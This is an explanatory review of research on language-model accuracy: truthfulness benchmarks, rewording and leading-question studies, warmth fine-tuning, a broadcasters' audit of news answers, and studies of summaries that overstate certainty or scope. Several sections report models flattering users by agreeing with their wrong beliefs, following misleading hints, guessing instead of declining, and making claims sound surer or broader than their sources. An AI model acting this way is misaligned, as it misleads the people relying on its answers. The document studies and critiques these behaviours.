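AA-Omniscience, a current benchmark of questions from technical fields, addresses the problem of saying less by penalizing wrong answers. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it gives positive points for a correct answer, negative points for a false one and nothing for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, a guess with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

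When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind it. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the company's ranking with an index of 67 and an accuracy of 79 per cent. Under the ±1 rule, those figures imply that it answers about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly and declines about 9 per cent. An earlier leader, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had an index of 13 and an accuracy of 54 per cent, which implies 41 per cent wrong and 5 per cent declined. The newer model answers far more questions correctly and guesses less, but it still seems to give wrong answers more often than it declines.

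*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages accuracy over four tests, in which models answer from supplied documents, images, memory and web searches. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, Gemini 3 Pro came first at the launch in December 2025 with 68.8, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 62.1 and GPT-5 with 61.8. Those models are now old, but Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much scores can vary behind an average, since it scored 69.0 with supplied documents and 46.1 with images.

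### The same question in other words

A truthfulness shift is the difference in accuracy between two conditions that should not affect whether the answer is right:

shift = accuracy in condition B − accuracy in condition A

Like any net shift, it can be zero even if many answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and then answers them again after someone rewords them:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
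|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80 per cent both times, so the shift is zero, yet 30 answers flipped.

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, count the two directions separately. They took 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics). One language model reworded the problems, another discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer, and a third marked the results. They tested eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

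In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly worked out the total price of four apples at $3 and two oranges at $5, but got it wrong when the problem described the seller as a grower at a farmers' market.

A problem counts as lost if the model gets the original right and at least one rewording wrong. It counts as gained if the model gets the original wrong and at least one rewording right. On GSM8K, four of the models did as follows:

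| Model | Accuracy, original wording | Lost | Gained | Gained minus lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 56.8% | 4.2% | −52.6 points | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 55.2% | 5.8% | −49.4 points | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 63.8% | 14.8% | −49.0 points | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 45.6% | 42.8% | −2.8 points | 94% |

Mistral-7B's losses and gains nearly cancel, although 88 per cent of the problems flipped at least once.

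Thakur and colleagues conclude that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because those models lose far more than they gain. Much of that difference is arithmetic, since a model that starts at 95 per cent can gain at most 5 points but can lose 95. The last column, which divides the losses by the number of answers the model originally got right, indicates the opposite. The two strongest models kept about 40 per cent of their right answers through every rewording, while Mistral-7B kept 6 per cent.

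The losses also depend on how many rewordings the researchers tried. If each one had an independent 5 per cent chance of breaking a right answer, 20 rewordings would break 64 per cent of right answers at least once, and 13 would break 49 per cent. The paper gives the average number of rewordings as 20.2 in one place and roughly 13 in another. All the rewordings together flipped 67.2 per cent of problems. In the researchers' subsampling, a single random rewording flipped 30 per cent of those, or about 20 per cent of all problems. The 20 per cent figure is more useful for someone who asks a question once, and it is still a large effect for a change that shouldn't matter.

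The losses also follow a pattern. Models lost 48.9 per cent of their correct answers when a problem was broken into a series of smaller questions, but 11.7 per cent when whitespace was added. The same kinds of rewording tended to do the most damage across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. Models still lost 18.5 per cent of the correct answers to which they had given the highest probabilities, compared with 38.1 per cent of those with the lowest.

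Some of the rewordings may have changed the meaning of the problems as well as the wording. The techniques include "content removal" and "added ambiguity", and only a language model checked that the answer stayed the same. Nobody compared its verdicts, or those of the model that marked the answers, with a person's. When Thakur and colleagues put other models in these roles, the average loss fell from 45.9 per cent of problems to between 34.0 and 36.2 per cent. The ranking of the tested models from most to least fragile hardly changed, so it is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

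### Questions that suggest an answer

People often put their own guess into a question. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects nine open models, using cases from law, medicine and finance. In one case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts had classified this as a question about courts. The models had to say whether it was a courts question, whether it was a consumer question, and whether negated statements such as "This is not a consumer question, correct?" were right. Multiple-choice versions offered four categories, and one of these versions named no category in the question itself.

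On that neutral version, the models scored between 55 and 62 per cent. When the question named a category, accuracy depended heavily on which one it named:

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | −50.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | −6.3 points |
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | −60.4 points |
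| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | −19.2 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | −60.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | −33.9 points |

The shift is smaller in the larger model of each family. If the test included only prompts that name the right answer, the small Llama would wrongly appear 17 points better than the large one, because a model that agrees with everything would score well.

Kim and colleagues also report strict accuracy, which counts a case as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. It was zero for all nine models on yes/no questions and between 1.4 and 35.2 per cent on multiple choice. In their abstract, they contrast this fragility with strong accuracy on individual versions, but average accuracy was only 48 to 60 per cent on multiple choice and 52 to 61 per cent on yes/no questions, where random guessing would score about 50 per cent.

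Strict accuracy is also very demanding. Each yes/no case came in about 63 versions, and a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each version right would get every version right in only 4 per cent of cases. A strict score of zero could therefore result from either susceptibility to framing or ordinary error. The shifts in the table distinguish the two, because the errors move in the direction of the hint.

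Negated questions are also a problem because a person who agrees that something is not a consumer question might reply "No, it isn't", which the marking scheme would count as wrong. The models also had to answer within eight tokens on yes/no questions and sixteen on multiple choice, without reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer.

When the researchers kept the question neutral but added a reason that pointed to a wrong option, the nine models scored 67 to 85 per cent, higher than on the neutral question alone. A misleading reason shouldn't improve accuracy, so these versions probably also differed from the neutral one in some other way.

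Kim and colleagues also tested slanted instructions on a simulated household robot that used GPT-4.1 mini for planning. The robot completed 55 per cent of the task on average when the slant was helpful and 52 per cent when it was misleading, a much smaller shift than in the small models' multiple-choice answers.

### Training for a warmer tone

Studies can also vary the model instead of the question. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, asked whether friendlier models are less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving the content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models, ranging from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

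The warm and original versions answered questions on general knowledge, popular misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points. The increase was 4.9 points for general knowledge and 8.6 for medicine. The error rate rose by 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and by about 11 when the user stated a wrong belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the 7.43-point average for plain questions.

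Ibrahim and colleagues checked several possible causes of the increase in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and GSM8K, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm replies were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. In the most informative check, they trained three models on the same conversations with cold replies, which were direct and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', so training on these conversations didn't by itself make the models less accurate.

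The title of their preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), was more categorical. A reply to it argues that even the softer version blames the wrong thing. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, rebuilt the training set from the same public source, enlarged it to 15,870 conversations and added a control that the original study lacked: training on the replies as they stood, with no change of tone. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with about 8 billion parameters. Three of the tests were also in the original study, and the average changes in accuracy across the three models were:

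| Test | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −7.0 points | −5.7 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | −7.0 points | −6.7 points |
| MedQA (medicine) | −5.0 points | −5.3 points |

Warmth made almost no difference here. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training examples (long chats) and the test (short factual questions).

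Both results may be right. The reply used only small models and nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues, who ran their cold control on larger models. The one small model in their study was the one that lost general ability. But a cold rewrite isn't neutral, since training a model to be direct and concise might improve its accuracy and so widen the gap between cold and warm. Training the larger models on unchanged replies would help settle the question.

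Some evidence in the reply itself suggests that a warm tone can reduce accuracy. When Shi and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, without training it to be, its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 73.2 to 62.0 per cent. Distribution shift from training can't explain that drop, though strict marking might explain part of it if chattier answers matched the answer key less often. The prompt with the best TriviaQA score told the model to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones, so it seems possible to add warmth without losing accuracy.

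The reply is least informative about agreement with users' false beliefs, where the original study found some of its largest effects. Before any training, the three models sided with the user in 94 to 96 per cent of the test items, which left little room for warmth to increase agreement. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) studies the same question through role-play with 13 models and 275 personas, and reports that agreeable personas make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear. But it used opinion questions, so it measured agreement more than accuracy.

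Test conditions can change accuracy more than any of these treatments. On GSM8K, Shi and colleagues measured 39 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 83 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Thakur and colleagues had the models reason step by step and measured 83 per cent for the Llama model and 48 per cent for the Qwen model. A shift of 7 points is therefore meaningful only if everything else in the test stays the same.

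### Journalists' ratings of answers about news

Benchmarks need an answer key, which is hard to write for current news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists rate the answers instead. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, they put 30 common questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions, on which the main percentages are based, and 353 answers to questions of local interest.

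The journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or marked "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader, and a lesser one counted as "some issues". An answer with no direct link to any source was automatically rated as having a significant sourcing issue. Overall, 81 per cent of answers had at least some issue and 45 per cent had a significant one.

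| Significant issue | All answers | Gemini | Other three assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 76% | 34% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 72% | 18% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 18–22% | 18–22% each |
| Missing context | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Editorialising | 6% | 11% | 5% |

Gemini's citations account for much of the headline figure. Quotations aside, Gemini had the lowest rate of significant inaccuracies, at 14 per cent.

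The 20 per cent for accuracy isn't comparable with a claim-level score, because one serious error is enough to mark the whole answer as inaccurate. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they can give very different error rates for the same assistant. If each claim has an independent 98 per cent chance of being true, about 18 per cent of ten-claim answers will contain at least one false claim.

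Several errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, and Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Alessa and colleagues measured errors on news from after the training cutoff in models working from memory. Such errors evidently persist when an assistant can search the web. The assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent.

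Context issues include statements that are accurate but misleading. For example, ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which suggests about one in nine. According to the source, researchers recorded 219 events, had enough information to study 29 in detail, and found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29. Copilot had the highest rate of context issues, at 23 per cent, probably because its answers were the shortest.

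Editorialising meant adding a judgement that readers might attribute to the broadcaster, so the 6 per cent refers only to the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content. For example, Perplexity called Trump's tariff formula "politically motivated", which neither of its cited sources did. The standard was strict enough to include Gemini's statement, attributed to the German broadcaster ARD, that it is crucial to limit the rise in global temperatures.

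The audit has no human baseline because the journalists didn't rate news articles by the same rules, and the EBU acknowledges that all media organisations sometimes make errors of this type. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for readers. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 to 67 per cent across broadcasters, and according to the report, differences in how they applied the scale probably contributed.

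Only the BBC had an earlier round, from December 2024, for comparison. In its data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent of 362 to 37 per cent of 237. Chance would rarely produce a drop of that size. Significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent, and with these sample sizes chance would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. Missing context fell from 22 to 13 per cent, and confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 per cent.

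The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round's results look worse. But the organisers had to choose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing. Assistants do badly on such stories, so this should have made the second round's results look better.

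## Claims made more certain or more general than the source

A rewrite can keep the subject, the numbers and the direction of a result and still overstate it. Take an invented finding:

> In a 12-week trial with 60 adults who slept badly, an evening walk may have shortened the time they took to fall asleep.

A model could drop "may" and write that the evening walk shortened the time participants took to fall asleep. It could switch to the present tense and leave out the participants: "Evening walks help people fall asleep faster." Or it could turn the finding into advice and tell people who sleep badly to take a walk.

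Dropping "may" changes the claim's certainty. The other two rewrites also change its scope, meaning the people and times it applies to. Certainty and scope can change independently. "Evening walks may help people fall asleep" keeps the doubt but no longer limits the claim to the 60 adults, while "the walk definitely helped these 60 adults" keeps that limit but removes the doubt. Belem and colleagues measured certainty and Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope, so their figures aren't two estimates of the same thing.

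### Measuring expressed certainty

Belem and colleagues define the rate of certainty distortion as the share of rewrites that express more or less certainty than their source, and they also count increases and decreases separately. In one increase, Gemini changed a study's claim that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time to a claim that it "is". In one decrease, a rewrite turned a recommendation to exercise for longer into a suggestion.

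Existing classifiers that score one sentence at a time were too coarse to measure these changes. One gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it. The researchers therefore had their judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts directly, without being told which was the original, on a five-point scale from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". The judge compared each pair in both orders. If its two verdicts agreed on the direction but not the strength, the researchers used the weaker one.

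In the validation study, each of the 129 people compared 20 pairs from a pool of 240. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched their consensus better than the average person did, so it is a better guide to that consensus than one more annotator. But people who agree this little can't settle whether a particular rewrite is more certain than its source.

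### Rates by task and model

Five models paraphrased 397 single-sentence scientific findings and also rewrote them for *The New York Times*. The models also paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports and, as a separate task, simplified them. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Ratios in the table are the number of upward changes divided by the number of downward changes.

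| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Ratio, science | Ratio, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
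| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Three of the five models tended towards greater certainty in science, and four did in radiology. The sources could explain part of this tendency, because a heavily hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than to lose it. To check this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the sources with the most certain quarter. In science, every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain sentences, but weakened only 20 to 50 per cent of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about 20 per cent of the most certain sentences.

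Belem and colleagues suggest that rates are lower in radiology because a model may have been trained on similar scientific claims but has no prior information about an individual patient. But the prompts also differed. The scientific paraphrase prompt included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the text, which would push models to replace "may" or "suggests". The radiology paraphrase prompt had no such instruction, and the simplification prompt required models to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations. These differences could explain some or all of the gap.

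Shortening explains only part of the overstatement. Hedges take up words, and shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than the source. But even among news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models raised certainty in roughly half of cases.

Larger models from the same companies changed certainty too, but not always upward. These are the results for news rewriting, with decreases calculated as the total minus the increases:

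| Model | Changed | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44.3% | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75.3% | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The "general bias toward inflating expressed certainty" described in the paper's abstract doesn't hold for every model and task. GPT-5.4 weakened claims twice as often as it strengthened them, but in X-ray paraphrases it made 16.2 per cent of sentences more certain and 2.8 per cent less certain.

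Human journalists also change how certain a claim sounds. The scientific findings were paired with sentences from real news coverage, and the same judge found a difference in certainty in 23.9 per cent of those pairs. That is about half the lowest rate for the five models in the first table. The comparison is loose because the journalists weren't rewriting a single sentence on request and could put a caveat elsewhere in the article.

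The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompt. Telling models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced the number of changes, but the changes still tended to increase certainty. Adding "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text" made increases and decreases about equally common. With all three instructions, the average rate of changes in certainty fell from 50.6 to 40.1 per cent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 per cent for news. The rewrites were no longer overconfident on average, but each still had about a 40 per cent chance of making a claim stronger or weaker than the original.

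### How much the judge's errors could add

As with the tone labels for product reviews, false alarms count as changes and raise the rate. An early test gives some idea of how common false alarms are. The researchers had models reword 100 findings without changing their certainty, and a previous version of the judge marked 9 as more certain and 4 as less certain. (Another 25 got inconsistent verdicts in the two orders.) If the judge raises a false alarm on a share f of the unchanged rewrites and misses no real changes, then

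measured rate = t + f(1 − t)

where t is the true rate. With f at 13 per cent, Claude Haiku's 48.1 per cent on scientific paraphrases corresponds to a true rate of about 40 per cent. GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5 per cent on simplified X-ray sentences could be noise alone.

The real f could be higher, because the test pairs differed by only a few words, far fewer than ordinary paraphrases do. It could also be lower, because three of the researchers agreed poorly when they labelled such pairs by hand (κ of about 0.22), so some of the 13 may be real differences.

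Equal numbers of false alarms in each direction would exaggerate how often models change a claim's certainty and understate how one-sided the changes are. For example, if a model strengthens 30 claims and weakens 10, a ratio of 3, five false alarms in each direction would raise the measured counts to 35 and 15, a ratio of 2.3. The 9-to-4 split comes from too small a sample to show whether the judge's errors are balanced.

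The threshold for counting a change affects the rates even more than the false alarms do. When Belem and colleagues counted only changes judged "clearly" more certain, the rates for news rewriting fell from 44–75 per cent to 4.3–15.6 per cent. The judge therefore considered most of the changes in the original count slight. Four of the five models still strengthened claims 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as they weakened them.

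A second evaluator, one of the older classifiers, found changes in 29 to 42 per cent of the news rewrites. The main judge found that Llama 3.3 weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them, but the classifier rated 11.8 per cent of the model's X-ray paraphrases as more certain and only 1.2 per cent as less certain. The evidence for an overall lean towards certainty is therefore stronger than the evidence about individual models.

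### From the people studied to people in general

Peters and Chin-Yee had ten models summarise 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Some of the models also summarised 100 full medical articles. The researchers collected 4,900 summaries in all and looked for three types of broad conclusion:

| Type | Narrower wording | Broader wording |
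|---|---|---|
| Generic: a claim about a whole category, without a quantity | Some people benefit from the diet | People benefit from the diet |
| Present tense | Coffee did not cause extra heartbeats | Coffee does not cause extra heartbeats |
| Advice | The results support using the diet | Doctors should consider the diet |

A text counted as "generalised" if it contained at least one of these and as "restricted" otherwise. Two researchers coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them. Agreement was high, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.95, so this measure is much more repeatable than a judgement of certainty.

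One abstract reported that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood-sugar control in young people more than a placebo did. It specified two weekly doses, a 26-week period and the other treatments the patients could be taking. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo.

On the 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which were already generalised, the models that received both a simple request and a request for accuracy did as follows:

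| Model | Generalised, simple prompt | Generalised, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The accuracy prompt, which told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, made generalised conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude. Across the study, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to how people think of something more when they try not to, though they note that nobody has tested the idea on models.

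A simpler explanation is that the instruction never mentioned scope. A model can state a finding in the present tense without getting any detail wrong. Instructions that named the property to preserve did remove the tendency to make claims more certain, whereas general instructions to keep the meaning and not hallucinate did not. Length may also contribute, because one broad sentence makes a whole summary count as generalised. If the accuracy prompt produced longer summaries, the rate could rise even if the typical sentence was no broader.

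Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 40 generalised summaries of 100 medical abstracts, of which only 20 were themselves generalised. It broadened 22 restricted abstracts and narrowed 2 generalised ones, a split that would almost never occur by chance if both changes were equally likely. The paper nevertheless reports no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the abstracts, and recommends Claude for summarising science. That result comes from a regression that combined several conditions, and doesn't mean that the model kept to the scope of its sources.

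### What doubled odds mean

For all models combined, the paper reports that summaries of abstracts were "twice as likely" to contain generalised conclusions as the abstracts themselves. Since 54 per cent of the abstracts did, this can't mean 108 per cent. The figure is an odds ratio, and the odds of something with probability p are

odds = p/(1 − p)

A share of 54 per cent has odds of 0.54/0.46, or 1.17. Doubling the odds gives 2.35, which corresponds to a probability of 2.35/3.35, or about 70 per cent. The share rises by 16 percentage points, to 1.3 times its original value. Doubling the odds from the medical abstracts' base of 20 per cent would give 33 per cent.

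The difference becomes very large when rates are high. The paper describes Llama 3.3's tendency as 39 times that of the abstracts, but on the medical abstracts its share was 89 per cent, about 4.5 times the abstracts' own 20 per cent.

The same caution applies to the odds ratio of 4.85 between the models and the expert writers of *NEJM Journal Watch*. For illustration, if 20 per cent of the experts' summaries were generalised, that ratio would mean 55 per cent of the models' summaries were. The ratio also varied widely between models. It was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo with fixed settings, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles, so these papers can be summarised without broadening their claims.

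### Is the abstract too cautious a standard?

Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that an abstract is one of the most constrained parts of a paper, especially in an elite medical journal. Researchers interpret their results more freely in the discussion section, and readers expect a summary to include some interpretation too. On this view, the study measures how far summaries depart from the wording of abstracts but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

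Some of the study's figures support the objection. Of the 200 abstracts, 108 were generalised, but only 20 of those came from medical journals, so 88 of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The older models hardly changed that number. Subtracting their medical results from their totals shows that, with the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo produced 91 generalised summaries of the multidisciplinary abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo 88, Claude 2 86 and Llama 2 83. Almost all the net broadening by these models was in medicine, where leading journals prefer to report results in the past tense.

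The measure is also very sensitive to tense. In all eight combinations of older model and prompt that the paper breaks down, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" therefore counts as much as leaving the doses and the 26 weeks out of the dulaglutide summary.

Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims can be justified and useful. They use the source as the standard because someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text. The scientists who wrote it may have avoided a broader conclusion because they lacked the evidence for it, and a model given only the abstract has no basis for broadening their conclusion.

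There is also some evidence that abstracts aren't especially cautious. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used one model, GPT-OSS 120B, to rate how strongly papers in eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion, not the abstract. This is the opposite of what the objection assumes, but MDPI published all eight journals, and the ratings measured the strength of claims, not their scope. *RIGOURATE* (2026) avoids this dispute by comparing claims with the evidence in the paper itself, which could also show when an abstract overstates the paper's results.

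The wording of a research conclusion modestly affects how widely readers apply it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people and two chatbots 18 conclusions in generic, past-tense and hedged versions. On a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people", respondents rated the past-tense versions 0.36 points narrower than the generic ones and the hedged versions 0.30 points narrower. The past-tense versions also scored slightly higher on credibility, so writers can keep to the past tense without losing trust.

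### Evidence from newer models

The study of scope tested models that are now old. The closest thing to a direct retest is a footnote by Grawitch, who tried the study's three prompts on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The broad conclusions "did not reliably appear", but Grawitch used only one text, the study itself, and calls the test anecdotal.

Belem and colleagues ran a larger but less direct test, in which five models paraphrased and summarised 500 abstracts from five fields. The judge matched each claim in the output with its counterpart in the abstract, then compared their certainty. Certainty changed in 15 to 25 per cent of the claims, a smaller share than in the single-sentence tasks, but increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. If those figures are right, models in 2026 still overstated certainty more often than they understated it, and the imbalance was greater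 for whole abstracts than for single sentences. However, the researchers hadn't validated this version of the judge against human judgements, and it measured only certainty, so the test can't show whether newer models still broaden the scope of claims.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) examines systems that gather research and write up an answer. These systems sometimes dropped the conditions under which a result held, or combined separately supported findings into a conclusion that none of the sources supported. The problem was worse when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising. Such a question presupposes a winner, so qualifications that make the comparison less clear are easy to drop.

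### Opposite results for low temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, it always picks the most probable next word. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76 per cent lower at 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 for high-stakes summaries. However, Belem and colleagues found that certainty distortion was 9 to 20 per cent higher at 0 than at their usual setting of 1, mostly because there were more upward changes in certainty.

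Both can be true, because lowering the temperature favours the most probable wording, whether or not that wording keeps the source's hedge. Suppose a model gives "shows" a probability of 60 per cent and "suggests" 40 per cent. At a temperature of 1 it writes "suggests" four times in ten, and at 0 it never does. If the probabilities were reversed, a temperature of 0 would always preserve the hedge. When a summariser can reuse the abstract's wording, the original past tense may well be its most probable choice, but when a model has to avoid the source's phrases, the original hedge may not be.

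This explanation is untested, and the studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures. The size of the 76 per cent reduction is puzzling too. Applied to the odds, it would lower a share of 70 per cent to 36 per cent, well below the 54 per cent of abstracts that were already generalised. Only 400 of the summaries used a temperature of 0, so the recommendation is based on far fewer summaries than the study's total.

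### Why models might overstate

A model's agreement with a scientific claim doesn't seem to explain why it strengthens that claim when rewriting it. Belem and colleagues asked models how far they supported each claim, compared the answers with how the claim changed in rewriting, and found a correlation of about −0.1.

Another explanation is that models learned to overstate from human writing. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee points out that human experts also overgeneralize, for instance from Western samples to everyone. Science journalism could also have taught models to replace "suggests" with "discovered". But imitation of average human text can't be the whole explanation, since models changed certainty more often than the journalists did. *Discourse Realization of Generics in Human and LLM-generated Texts* (Fomsgaard, Pastor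 and colleagues, 2026) also found that human texts were less generic than those written by models.

Language models may also be making researchers' own writing sound more certain. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell by 22.8 per cent after language models came into use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. The drop could come from researchers using models that remove hedges, but the figures don't establish the cause. A study cited by Thelwall found that hedging was already declining in the journal *Science* between 1997 and 2021.

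Both groups of researchers also suspect the later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly. If raters prefer confident, broad answers to carefully qualified ones, the model will learn to write that way. ChatGPT-5's answers give some evidence of such a preference. When Peters and colleagues asked for the best way to report a moderate, statistically significant effect, it chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people. One reason it gave was that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek, however, mostly chose "This study suggests", as people did, although an earlier DeepSeek model had broadened the claims in many of the medical abstracts. The wording a model chooses when asked may therefore be a poor guide to how it summarises.

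Belem and colleagues cite earlier work on question answering, which found that a preference for confident wording emerged after this stage of training. Neither study compared the same model before and after that training on a rewriting task, which would be the most direct way to test whether the training causes the overstatement.

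## Framing and tone in summaries of news

A news summary can state every claim with the right certainty and scope and still push readers towards one interpretation of an event. Communication researchers call this framing. Studies of news summaries usually cite the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" to promote a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Writers can make a fact more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, by placing it first, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol.

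Entman's main example is American foreign news during the Cold War. This coverage presented certain civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and recommended American support for the other side. Omissions matter as much. Before the Gulf War, American coverage compared attacking Iraq immediately with trying sanctions first, but hardly mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reporter could give both sides of that debate equal space and still leave out a third option.

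A frame is easy to confuse with tone, with political slant or with the framing effect from psychology. In this invented library closure, each row changes only one of them:

| What changes | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | The council will close Elm Street library, saving £200,000 a year. | The council will close Elm Street library, which had 9,000 visits last year. |
| Tone | The council will close Elm Street library to save £200,000 a year. | In a dismal end to the year, the council will close Elm Street library to save £200,000 a year. |
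| Slant (both parties wrote the plan) | The Greens' plan will save £200,000 a year. | The Liberals' plan will save £200,000 a year. |
| Readers' choice (framing effect) | "The plan keeps three of our four libraries": 60% approve. | "The plan closes one of our four libraries": 45% approve. |

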